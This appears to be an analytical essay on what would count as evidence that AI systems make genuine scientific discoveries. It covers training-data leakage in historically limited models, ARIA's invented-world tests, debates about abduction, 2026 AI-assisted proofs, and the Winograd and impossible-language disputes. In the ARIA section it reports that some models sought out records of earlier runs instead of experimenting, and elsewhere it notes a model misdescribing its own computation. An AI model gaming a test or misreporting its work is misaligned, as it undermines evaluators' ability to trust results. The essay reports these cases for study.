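The last column can understate leakage, because a model that recalls little of what it has read will also recall little of what has leaked. If models recall leaked events as easily as older ones, the true share of leaked events is about 1.7% for talkie, 3% for TypewriterLM and 1.5% for GPT-1900. These estimates are rough, since each rests on a handful of answers, some of which may have been lucky guesses. But they suggest that GPT-1900's low figure mostly reflects its poor memory.

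Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series of publications. Their filter had dated each volume by the year its series began, so later volumes got through. This kind of mistake could ruin an Einstein test, because Einstein published his main account of general relativity in 1916 in *Annalen der Physik*, a journal founded in the 1790s.

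Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining, when developers teach a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used one current Claude model to rate talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this influenced talkie, and an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists after this training. Hla's model learned from answers that a modern language model had written freely. The modern model's training data would have covered light quanta, which is another reason to be cautious about the answer on pulses.

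TypewriterLM has stricter safeguards. Its practice answers could contain only words from the old passage they were based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This makes it harder for a modern model to introduce ideas, though ideas can also enter through the choice of which passages to keep.

A low leak rate for historical events doesn't show that the training data are free of later physics, and one leaked paper might be enough to reveal the discovery. Testers could measure how much a leak would help by training a second copy of the model with a few of Einstein's later papers added. If the second copy did no better, a small leak would be an unlikely explanation for the first one's success. If the added papers led it to produce general relativity, the testers would need to be far more confident in their filter.

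### What a failure would show

So far these models have mostly failed, as expected given how little text they had to learn from. TypewriterLM's collection has only 54 billion tokens, and much of the old text that survives is in poor condition. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, training on machine transcriptions of old books gave models only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

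Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be very weak by the standards of late 2026, so we could infer little from its failure about what a current system could do with the same evidence. Nobody can train a current system without the modern text that makes it so capable.

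Language is a further obstacle to rediscovering general relativity. The models talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from wrote in German. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out the mathematics he needed in a long paper in French.

Nearly everyone alive in 1911, including nearly every physicist, would also have failed Hassabis's test. That doesn't matter for his purpose, because he wants a system that can do everything humans can do, including what Einstein did. But failing the test is not evidence that a model only predicts patterns, unless almost all people also only predict patterns.

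Easier discoveries would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest several from after talkie's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what machines can compute. Several people reached equivalent definitions of computation around the same time, so Turing's was probably within reach of a good mathematician who had read the right work. A series of such targets, from minor patents to general relativity, would show roughly where a model's ability stops.

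### Rules that appear in no text

Testers can use current models without restricting their training data if they invent what is to be discovered. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built five simulated worlds whose rules differ from the real world's. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, in which several copies of a language model share the work of a scientist. One copy explores the world, another proposes hypotheses, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. They repeat these steps until they conclude that they have found all the rules or 24 hours have passed.

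Each world has about five rules and three to six instruments. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in future training data. It ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules in the best run.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | All five | Two |
| Ecology | Three at most | Three at most |
| Genetics | Three at most | Three at most |
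| Physics | Three at most | Three at most |

Stored answers can't explain these successes if the rules really are new. A model also had to choose its own experiments, so it couldn't just continue a prepared list of results. GPT-5.5's complete success in chemistry is therefore better evidence of a general method than anything the models trained on old text have done. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

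However, the scoring was generous. ARIA did not deduct marks for wrong rules, so a model that proposed more rules would have had more chances to be right. Taking the best of three runs also hides how reliable a model is, though less than talkie's 100 attempts did.

In ARIA's early runs, some of the models found the records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run from the others. Removing an answer from the training data is not enough if the system can find it during the test.

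A rule can be new to a model and still resemble rules it has read about. Suppose that gravity in an invented world weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. No text describes that world, but a model that has read about gravity could try the cube early. Finding the rule would take careful experiments and a general way of using them, but not a new concept. Einstein, by contrast, had to change what physicists meant by space and time. ARIA's results therefore don't settle whether a model could make that kind of change, and ARIA calls for experiments that would settle it.

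### The step that Zahavy thinks is missing

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't make the kind of discovery that Hassabis's test asks for. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, which the history of general relativity can illustrate:

- **Induction** finds a rule in many observations. Galileo's and Newton's experiments supported the rule that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.
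- **Deduction** works out what follows from a rule. If gravity and acceleration have the same effects, then gravity must bend light.
- **Abduction** proposes an explanation for something surprising. Bodies all fall alike because gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally.

Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He thinks a current model could plausibly have derived general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but could not have come up with those assumptions itself, particularly the equivalence principle.

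Zahavy first argues that the data gave little reason to replace Newton's theory, which fitted the observations extremely well. Experiments had shown that gravity acts on all bodies alike to about one part in a billion, and the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, seemed to be due to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein also could not have deduced the equivalence principle, because it was one of his premises. Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached it by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a system that learns only from language lacks the physical experience to do the same.

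The first half of this argument is persuasive about a system that learns only from measurements. Van Duijn and colleagues' account of the orbit experiments showed that a model can predict accurately without learning the right law. 张 adds that the model implied a different law of gravity for each planetary system, each with its own errors. But a language model also learns from what physicists wrote, and by 1907 they had written a great deal about what seemed wrong with Newton's ideas. Ernst Mach had criticised absolute space, and physicists knew that all bodies fall at the same rate but had no good explanation for it. Zahavy himself thinks that a model might identify the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism.

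The second half has the same form as the argument from an unfamiliar method, and it also needs the premise that there is no other way to make the discovery. Einstein's account of imagining physical sensations is good evidence of how he made his discovery, but it can't show that nobody could have made it differently.

Zahavy also says that ARC's coloured-grid puzzles already test part of abduction, because the solver has to explain examples that are too few for statistics. Models solve many of those puzzles, sometimes with the intended rule. He thinks models still lack the ability to imagine a revealing situation. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the one the title of his paper suggests.

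Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, also see a gap between current AI and Einstein, but would fill it differently. They observe that physics moved from predicting patterns to finding laws and then to theories based on principles, while prominent AI systems for physics have moved the other way, from finding equations towards pure prediction. This may reflect what people wanted to build more than what AI can do, since an accurate weather forecast is useful without a new theory. They want to add skills such as using symmetry, simplicity and new mathematics to guide a theory. If those skills are enough, a system may not need the simulated physical experience that Zahavy recommends.

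### What would refute him

Passing Hassabis's test would not refute Zahavy, because the training data could include the step he thinks is missing. Einstein published the idea behind the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article, and by 1911 he had also published the prediction that gravity bends light. A model trained on both would still have to find the right mathematics and connect it to the physics, which took Einstein until 1915. This would be an extraordinary achievement, but it is close to what Zahavy already thinks a model could do.

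A test of Zahavy's claim would have to use only training text from before 1907. The model would learn from text alone, since he expects that systems with realistic simulations of the physical world might succeed. The prompt could mention that all bodies fall alike, but it could not mention elevators, falling people or any link between gravity and acceleration. To pass, the model would have to propose that link as a principle and derive something new from it, such as the bending of light. The testers would fix the number of attempts beforehand, and physicists would grade the answers without knowing which came from the model.

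Testers would also need to decide how much of the idea was already available. Newton had noted in 1687 that if a group of bodies all accelerate equally in the same direction, they move relative to each other as they would without that acceleration. A model should pass if it applies this to everything in physics, including light, but not if it only restates it.

If a model passed, Zahavy could not reasonably reply that it had only combined ideas from its training text, because his claim is about what a model can do with those ideas alone. Failure by a model the size of talkie would give his claim little support, for the same reasons that apply to any small model's failure. His claim covers only the physical sciences, so new proofs in mathematics don't refute it.

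### What a pass would leave

A pass on a clean test would rule out a stored answer, one of the four ways to get an answer right. It would also make a surface cue very unlikely, if the prompt gave nothing away and the judges were not choosing the best of thousands of attempts. The likelihood ratio in favour of a more general method would then be very large, because it is hard to see how continuing familiar text could lead to a correct theory that contradicts most of that text. The method's reliability would depend on how many other discoveries it could make.

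A pass would not show whether the system had worked as Einstein did. Physicists later found another route to his equations, and Richard Feynman taught it in the 1960s. It starts by treating gravity as a force field in flat space, rather like the electromagnetic field, and requires the field's own energy to produce more gravity. Applying this requirement consistently leads to general relativity without Einstein's elevator thought experiment or any initial idea that space is curved. A system that took this route from the physics of 1911 would get full marks in a formal comparison, and only its working could show that it had not followed Einstein's.

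## New proofs and discoveries as the marker

Since nobody can train a current system only on text from before 1911, a more practical test is to give it a problem that is still open. If nobody has found the answer, no training text should contain it. This makes a new discovery an attractive marker, and people proposed it before any language model had clearly met it.

RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025) argues that if an AI model predicted an important new phenomenon and a laboratory confirmed it, people would struggle to deny that the model had some form of intelligence, because a novel prediction "cannot simply be pulled from the model's training dataset". It says progress will probably come most easily in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It also describes a stricter marker, a new concept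 that would make a person say "I get it now" and build on it. The commentary says an indisputable case is unlikely soon, because experts disagree about what is new and what is useful.

The first such results came in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians have described the ideas behind both results, or behind closely related ones, in enough detail to compare them with earlier human work.

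### Fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time, or "blow up". The official problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one.

Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent several years developing a way to construct such flows. Just before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao explained their strategy. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes the equations as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force it needs. The construction starts with a gentle flow and adds a fine ripple:

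N(u_low + u_high) = f_low + f_high

The ripple, u_high, should be fairly large, while the extra force, f_high, should be tiny. This is possible because, as Tao (2026) explains in a shorter post, the slower parts of the existing flow amplify the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects them. Adding finer and finer ripples makes the flow more irregular as the blow-up approaches, but the force remains well behaved.

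Keeping the force smooth is hard because all its derivatives have to stay finite. A ripple with a height of one millionth and a frequency of 1,000 has a slope of at most one thousandth, but its second derivative reaches 1 and its third reaches 1,000. The extra forces must therefore shrink much faster than the ripples get finer. For many equations, the earlier work had produced only a rough force.

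Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI heavily to find a variant that gave a smooth force for more equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Tao thought the variant was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. His account covers their proofs, not OpenAI's, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's system proceeded, but it does show that people had already opened a promising route to the result.

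The two men called an early AI-assisted version "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". An unreadable proof can easily seem alien, but Buckmaster could explain the underlying strategy of this one to Tao in half an hour on the phone.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that blow-up can happen without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says this proof follows one of the paths experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales. For example, each stage might look like the last at half the size and twice the speed, and take a quarter of the time. If the first stage lasts one second, all the stages together last 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit in that time.

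The proof then has to show that an exact flow exists close to the approximate one. In a simpler case, the same kind of reasoning shows that an exact square root of 2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, because 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more.

In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) described results that cast doubt on AI's promise for this problem and suggested "a more human path forward". By November, AI had helped people complete two approaches that people had already outlined.

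### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann thought it very likely that all the zeros within a certain strip lie on the strip's center line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value.

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) appeared the next day and reported that volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved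 the right statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. An undetected mistake is therefore not a serious explanation for this success.

According to Alpöge, the proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. The method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions.

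This worked for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. It was hard to transfer to whole numbers because repeated zeros involve derivatives, which whole numbers don't obviously have. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, an established tool that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work to the corresponding setting for the full problem. Claude then proposed that a sum over the numbers up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expects this step to astonish other mathematicians.

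The proof also uses much earlier human work. Based on a very early look, Tao thought it relied on the full power of modern research in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large project connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), an unfinished 265-page working guide, includes a list of the published results the code uses. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them.

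Tao listed the Riemann proof as the least digested of the November results, so it is too early to know how unfamiliar experts will find it. Alpöge's astonishment is some evidence that at least one step was unusual, but the best human proofs astonish experts too.

### A proof is not a record of the search

Most of the proof's 17 million lines came from how it was written up, not from how Alpöge and Claude found it. Its length therefore does not show that they took a non-human route, even though no person could write that much by hand. On 25 November, five days after the original proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the length.

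A proof shows why a theorem is true but seldom how someone found it, because mathematicians usually leave out their false starts. A machine that printed Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes might have remembered it, found it through a long search, or thought of it much as Euclid did, and the text would be the same in each case. Using familiar tools is equally poor evidence of a human route. A system might use theta lifts because it saw an analogy, or because it had tried thousands of other tools first.

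According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI's system used 10,000 agents, copies of a model that can each work on part of a task, and took 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. No individual works like this, but a research field does something similar when many people try different approaches and share what succeeds. The search was non-human in scale, but this doesn't show whether each agent's method was also non-human.

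A full record of the agents' work would be better evidence, but even detailed records have gaps. In August, Anthropic announced an earlier result about the zeta function, which Claude produced after being asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic also published one agent's record, which includes its working notes but replaces the model's private reasoning with the length of each pause. Even if the reasoning were included, researchers would need to check that it matched what the model computed, since Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a 1 when it had added by another method.

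### Could the proof have been in the training data?

A correct proof rules out a stored answer only if nobody had already written the proof somewhere the model could have read it. This condition is stricter for hard problems than for easy ones. Suppose that a system with a general method would solve a famous open problem with probability 0.01. A system that can only reproduce text would solve it with probability 0.4 if the proof was in its training data, and never otherwise. (These numbers are made up.)

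If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the training data contained an unnoticed proof, a success multiplies the odds that the system has a general method by 25 (0.01 / 0.0004, the chance of success with such a method divided by the chance without one). If the chance of an unnoticed proof is 1 in 100,000, a success multiplies those odds by 2,500. A small chance of a leak matters a lot because even a general method would usually fail on such a problem.

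For a famous problem, the chance of a leak is small. Anyone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis would have had a million-dollar prize as a reason to publish. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. It is very hard to believe that someone left a correct proof in an obscure document that every specialist overlooked.

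In a sense the system recombined published results, but number theorists do the same. Recombining them blindly would be hopeless, since a proof with just 100 steps and ten options at each step could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways. Rubinstein reports that one checker examined about 1.5 million declarations on which the Riemann theorems depend. Lean can reject a bad step, but it doesn't choose a good one to try next. Alpöge and Claude must have chosen well many times in an argument that no text contained, which is strong evidence that the choices came from something more general than copying.

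Alpöge, who knew the subject, selected the problem, proposed the analogy and recognised promising ideas. The proof is therefore better evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together than of what Claude could do alone.

### Mossel's case for opening the records

Mossel, writing in June 2026, holds that claims of machine reasoning can't be refuted while the companies' records stay closed. Each of the four things he wants published answers a particular doubt:

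- Searchable training data would show whether the result already existed.
- The full transcript would show how much the person contributed. It should include any summaries that the model carried over from earlier chats.
- The model itself would let others repeat the experiment. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to do this later.
- The training code would show how the developers produced the model.

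He also describes how a copied result can pass as new without anyone lying. A user asks a model whether a result is known, the model replies that its search didn't find it, and the user announces a discovery. This could easily happen with a minor lemma that only a few people in the world might recognise.

An overlooked earlier proof is much less likely with the Riemann hypothesis. A critic could refute the claim that Claude's proof was new by producing an earlier one, without access to Claude's training data, and thousands of mathematicians have the knowledge and the motive to look. Mossel's argument that closed data make such a claim irrefutable therefore seems too strong for a complete solution to a problem that an entire field was trying to solve.

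His argument is stronger on the question of where the ideas came from. Buckmaster has said that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes only after hearing about theirs. By his account, OpenAI staff first said that the model had produced the proof after being given only the problem statement, but he later learned that a team had tried several approaches and had given the model easier problems first. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced its model.

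Outsiders can't settle this without the records Mossel asks for. The prompts would show whether anyone steered the system towards the version of the problem that Alpöge and Buckmaster had chosen, which includes a smooth outside force. The training data would show whether the system had trained on their drafts.

Even if the drafts reached the model, it could not have copied the answer from them, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes. The drafts would have given it a method that was close to working. Extending that method to the full equations would still be difficult, but it is a smaller achievement than finding the method. The dispute is therefore more about how much OpenAI's system discovered than about whether it could do anything beyond copying.

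Mossel also points out that researchers seldom report failed attempts. A list of successes therefore doesn't show how reliable a system is. The missing failures matter less for deciding whether a famous proof was a copy, since a system that could only copy wouldn't produce a new proof however often it tried.

### Who gets the credit

Even a complete transcript would not settle how to divide the credit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea behind his own work, and believes Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

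The paper on the August zeta result names Claude as its author and credits Claude with the argument and its verification. It says Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. This breakdown is more useful than a single name because it separates finding an argument from choosing a problem and taking responsibility for the result.

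Credit is a poor measure of capability. If OpenAI failed to acknowledge a human idea, that would be unfair to the people who had it but would not make the system less able to use it. A student who solves a problem after a generous hint has also shown some ability, though less than one who needed no hint.

### Solving and understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They worry that companies will produce true statements faster than mathematicians can explain them, connect them with earlier work and teach them to students.

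Mathematicians named human understanding as their goal long before the AI result, so the medallists did not move the marker in response to it. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding". In June 2026, the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications reported a similar statement by Peter Scholze, who later signed the declaration (IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The RAND commentary had also ranked a new idea that people could grasp above a result from a black box.

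Solving a problem has become a less reliable sign of human understanding. The declaration says that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". People could hardly reach the end of a long proof without understanding much of it. The medallists now think that AI has broken this connection. That is a reason to stop using solutions to measure human understanding, but not a reason to deny that the system found them. The declaration is mainly about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't support the claim that AI cannot do mathematics, since the medallists say that it can.

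In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that OpenAI's system really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which people can understand and use, and argue that a solution needs both. They also apply this standard to people, since an inspiring argument with gaps can slow a field's progress. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, wants a proof because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

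This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a solution, but it is a poor test of a system's capability. If mathematicians spent two years turning a machine's proof into a clear textbook chapter, the problem would then count as solved on this account, although the machine had done nothing more. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, adds in his reply to the medallists that some human proofs are also too large for one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages by many authors.

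Understanding could still serve as a marker if someone specified what a system must do to show it. Examiners could ask the system to explain the Riemann proof to number theorists who had not studied it, then give those number theorists a new problem that the same ideas should help to solve. A control group would get only the Lean code and the same amount of time. If the first group did much better, the system would have shown that it could pass on ideas people can use, as AlphaZero's chess positions seem to have done for grandmasters. Failing this test would not count against a system's ability to prove theorems, since it might be very good at finding proofs but bad at explaining them.

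## Why it is hard to agree on a marker

A test of understanding, such as asking a system to teach number theorists its own proof, will persuade doubters only if they accept the test before they see the result. People have rarely agreed on a test in advance, and two long disputes about language show why. In one, AI systems passed a test and its creators then decided it had measured the wrong thing. In the other, researchers ran a test before the two sides had agreed what any result would mean.

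### Trophies and suitcases

In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed an alternative to Turing's test. It uses pairs of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The system has to work out what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A crude cue, such as picking the first noun, gives the same answer both times, so it gets one wrong. Levesque and colleagues concluded that a system would need to know something about objects and containers. They called the questions "Google-proof" because a large body of text would probably not help unless someone had posted the answers online.

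Six AI systems entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, which used 60 related problems about pronouns. The best got 58% right, and the others did no better than chance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that after researchers turned to large language models, accuracy on a standard set of 273 questions reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. People get about 95% right.

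Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to propose the challenge, were also authors of this later paper. They did not conclude that the systems had common sense. They concluded that the challenge had been a poor test of it, for several reasons:

- Word association is enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees.
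- Other researchers found that scores dropped significantly when they tightened the scoring and corrected for leaks from the training data.
- The questions covered only a small part of common sense. Hardly any, for example, dealt with what one person knows about another's beliefs.
- Models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

Word association can explain only a little of the success. A system that used it on those 37 questions and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. Even if word association accounts for correct answers on all 37, a system that scored 90.1% overall still got about 89% of the others right. Leaks are a more serious worry, because the questions had been on the web for years.

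Kocijan and colleagues also admit that the challenge's designers were wrong to assume that, because people seem to use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine must do so too. Critics who dismiss a machine for working strangely make the same assumption, that only one method can do the task. Here it led people to expect too much from a success, whereas those critics expect too little.

Some researchers questioned the standard before the systems passed. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding. He was partly right. Developers often tuned their systems on similar questions, but they started from models that had learned from ordinary text. In 2012, another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked the designers whether a pass alone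 would convince them that a system was intelligent, and a written answer would have made the later argument much shorter.

### Languages that no child could learn

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children learn to speak quickly because inborn limits rule out most conceivable grammars. Linguists call a language that breaks these limits impossible. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that language models "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the objection is that the models "learn too well". This objection is about route, because a model that masters an impossible language can do something people can't, and its success would be evidence that it does not learn as people do.

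Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this claim by training new copies of GPT-2 small on English text and on altered versions of the same text. The table shows simplified examples of how they altered "He cleans his very messy bookshelf".

| Alteration | Example | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | his bookshelf He messy cleans very | Hardest |
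| One fixed scramble for each sentence length | messy cleans bookshelf He very his | Next hardest |
| The whole sentence reversed | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | A little harder than English |
| The verb's ending moved four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf -s | Barely harder than English |

The measure of difficulty was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point. The version closest to ordinary English always had the lowest perplexity. The models learned where to predict the moved endings, but they predicted an ending more confidently when it came straight after the verb.

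Kallini and colleagues concluded that their results strongly challenged Chomsky's claim. They also invited its defenders to suggest impossible languages that they would find more informative. Several critics responded, but by then the results of the original experiment were known.

### The wrong languages, or the wrong measure

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objected to the moved endings. The altered language differs from English in two ways, because the ending is further from the verb and the speaker has to count words to place it. Either difference could have made it harder. Human languages often link words that are far apart, but they do so by phrases, not by counting. A fairer comparison would move the ending in both languages:

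- By phrase: He clean his bookshelf -s every Sunday morning.
- By counting: He clean his bookshelf every Sunday -s morning.

The ending follows the verb's object in the first sentence and the fourth word after the verb in the second.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argued that the hardest languages were hard for uninteresting reasons. A random order contains nothing to learn, and the fixed scrambles require a different order for every sentence length. They put more weight on the languages that GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English, and held that any such success shows that models do not learn as people do. This is a reasonable standard for a model of human learning, but the essay's claim is slightly different. "Equal facility" means no difference, while Kallini and colleagues found a small and consistent one,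 and nobody had said beforehand how small a difference would count as none.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 did better with the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give, but the results varied widely by alteration. It did better with the real language in eight of the nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two when it reversed whole sentences. GPT-2 may have biases that match human ones in some respects and not in others. Ziv and colleagues also used different tokenization and training settings from the original experiment, and they accept that such choices could have reversed the pattern.

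The results also depend on what researchers measure. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, gave eight models versions of a sentence about John craving a glass of cold water. If a model's probabilities reflect grammar, the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold" should get the lowest probability. The models consistently gave lower probabilities to nonsense such as "a glass of cold laptops", and about equally low probabilities to merely odd phrases such as "a glass of cold tears". A low probability therefore doesn't show that a model has detected a grammatical error.

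*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2026) found that models learned slightly unnatural versions of English and Japanese more slowly than the real ones, but eventually did about as well on some measures. Whether models learn both "with equal facility" could therefore depend on whether the test measures speed or the final score. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) point out in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* that this literature has relied largely on how much text a model needs.

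The evidence about people is thin too. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that raising children with only an impossible language would be deeply unethical. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes two substitutes. In one, researchers taught Christopher, an exceptionally gifted language learner, both Berber, a North African language, and Epun, an invented language with impossible rules. In the other, researchers taught people both possible and impossible rules, then scanned their brains. Neither shows what a child would do with an impossible language, so both sides are comparing models with a human limit that nobody has measured directly.

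### How a pass can count against the test

A test result supports or counts against a theory only when combined with other assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. Someone who expects a system without common sense to fail the Winograd questions also assumes that word association won't answer them, that the answers haven't leaked, and that no other method would work. If the system passes, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the pass doesn't show which.

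Suppose two observers both think there is a 10% chance that the test is flawed. They agree that a system with common sense would have a 90% chance of passing, and that one without it would have a 0.1% chance if the test is sound and a 50% chance if it is flawed. (These numbers are made up.) They differ only in how likely they thought the system was to have common sense.

| | Doubtful observer | Open-minded observer |
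|---|---|---|
| System has common sense, before the pass | 1% | 50% |
| System has common sense, after the pass | 15% | 95% |
| Test is flawed, before the pass | 10% | 10% |
| Test is flawed, after the pass | 85% | 15% |

The doubtful observer began almost certain that the test was sound and is now fairly sure that it is flawed, despite finding no flaw. Both observers have used Bayes' rule correctly on the same evidence, even though the doubtful observer's change of mind looks like an excuse to the other.

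The remedy is to check the test more thoroughly before using it on the system. If both observers had put the chance of a flaw at 0.1% instead of 10%, the doubtful one would have ended up 86% confident that the system had common sense. One good check is to give the test to simple programs that both sides agree have no common sense. If one passes, the test is flawed, and both sides find out before they have a result to defend.

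### When a late objection is fair

AI researchers have long complained that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Gilestro gives chess, Go and the Turing test as examples. In one recent version of the Turing test, judges mistook GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. Some people who had treated such a result as a meaningful threshold then said the test measured only fluency or deception.

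The complaint that sceptics keep changing their standard is fair only if the same people accepted the old one. Gilestro acknowledges that many philosophers had rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it. If one critic says that chess requires intelligence and another says that conversation does, a machine that learns chess refutes only the first, even though sceptics as a group seem to have moved from chess to conversation.

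A late objection can also be correct. For example, anyone can check whether people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees, without knowing how any AI system scored. An objection like this, unlike "it still doesn't really understand", can be checked, so it deserves consideration whenever it is raised.

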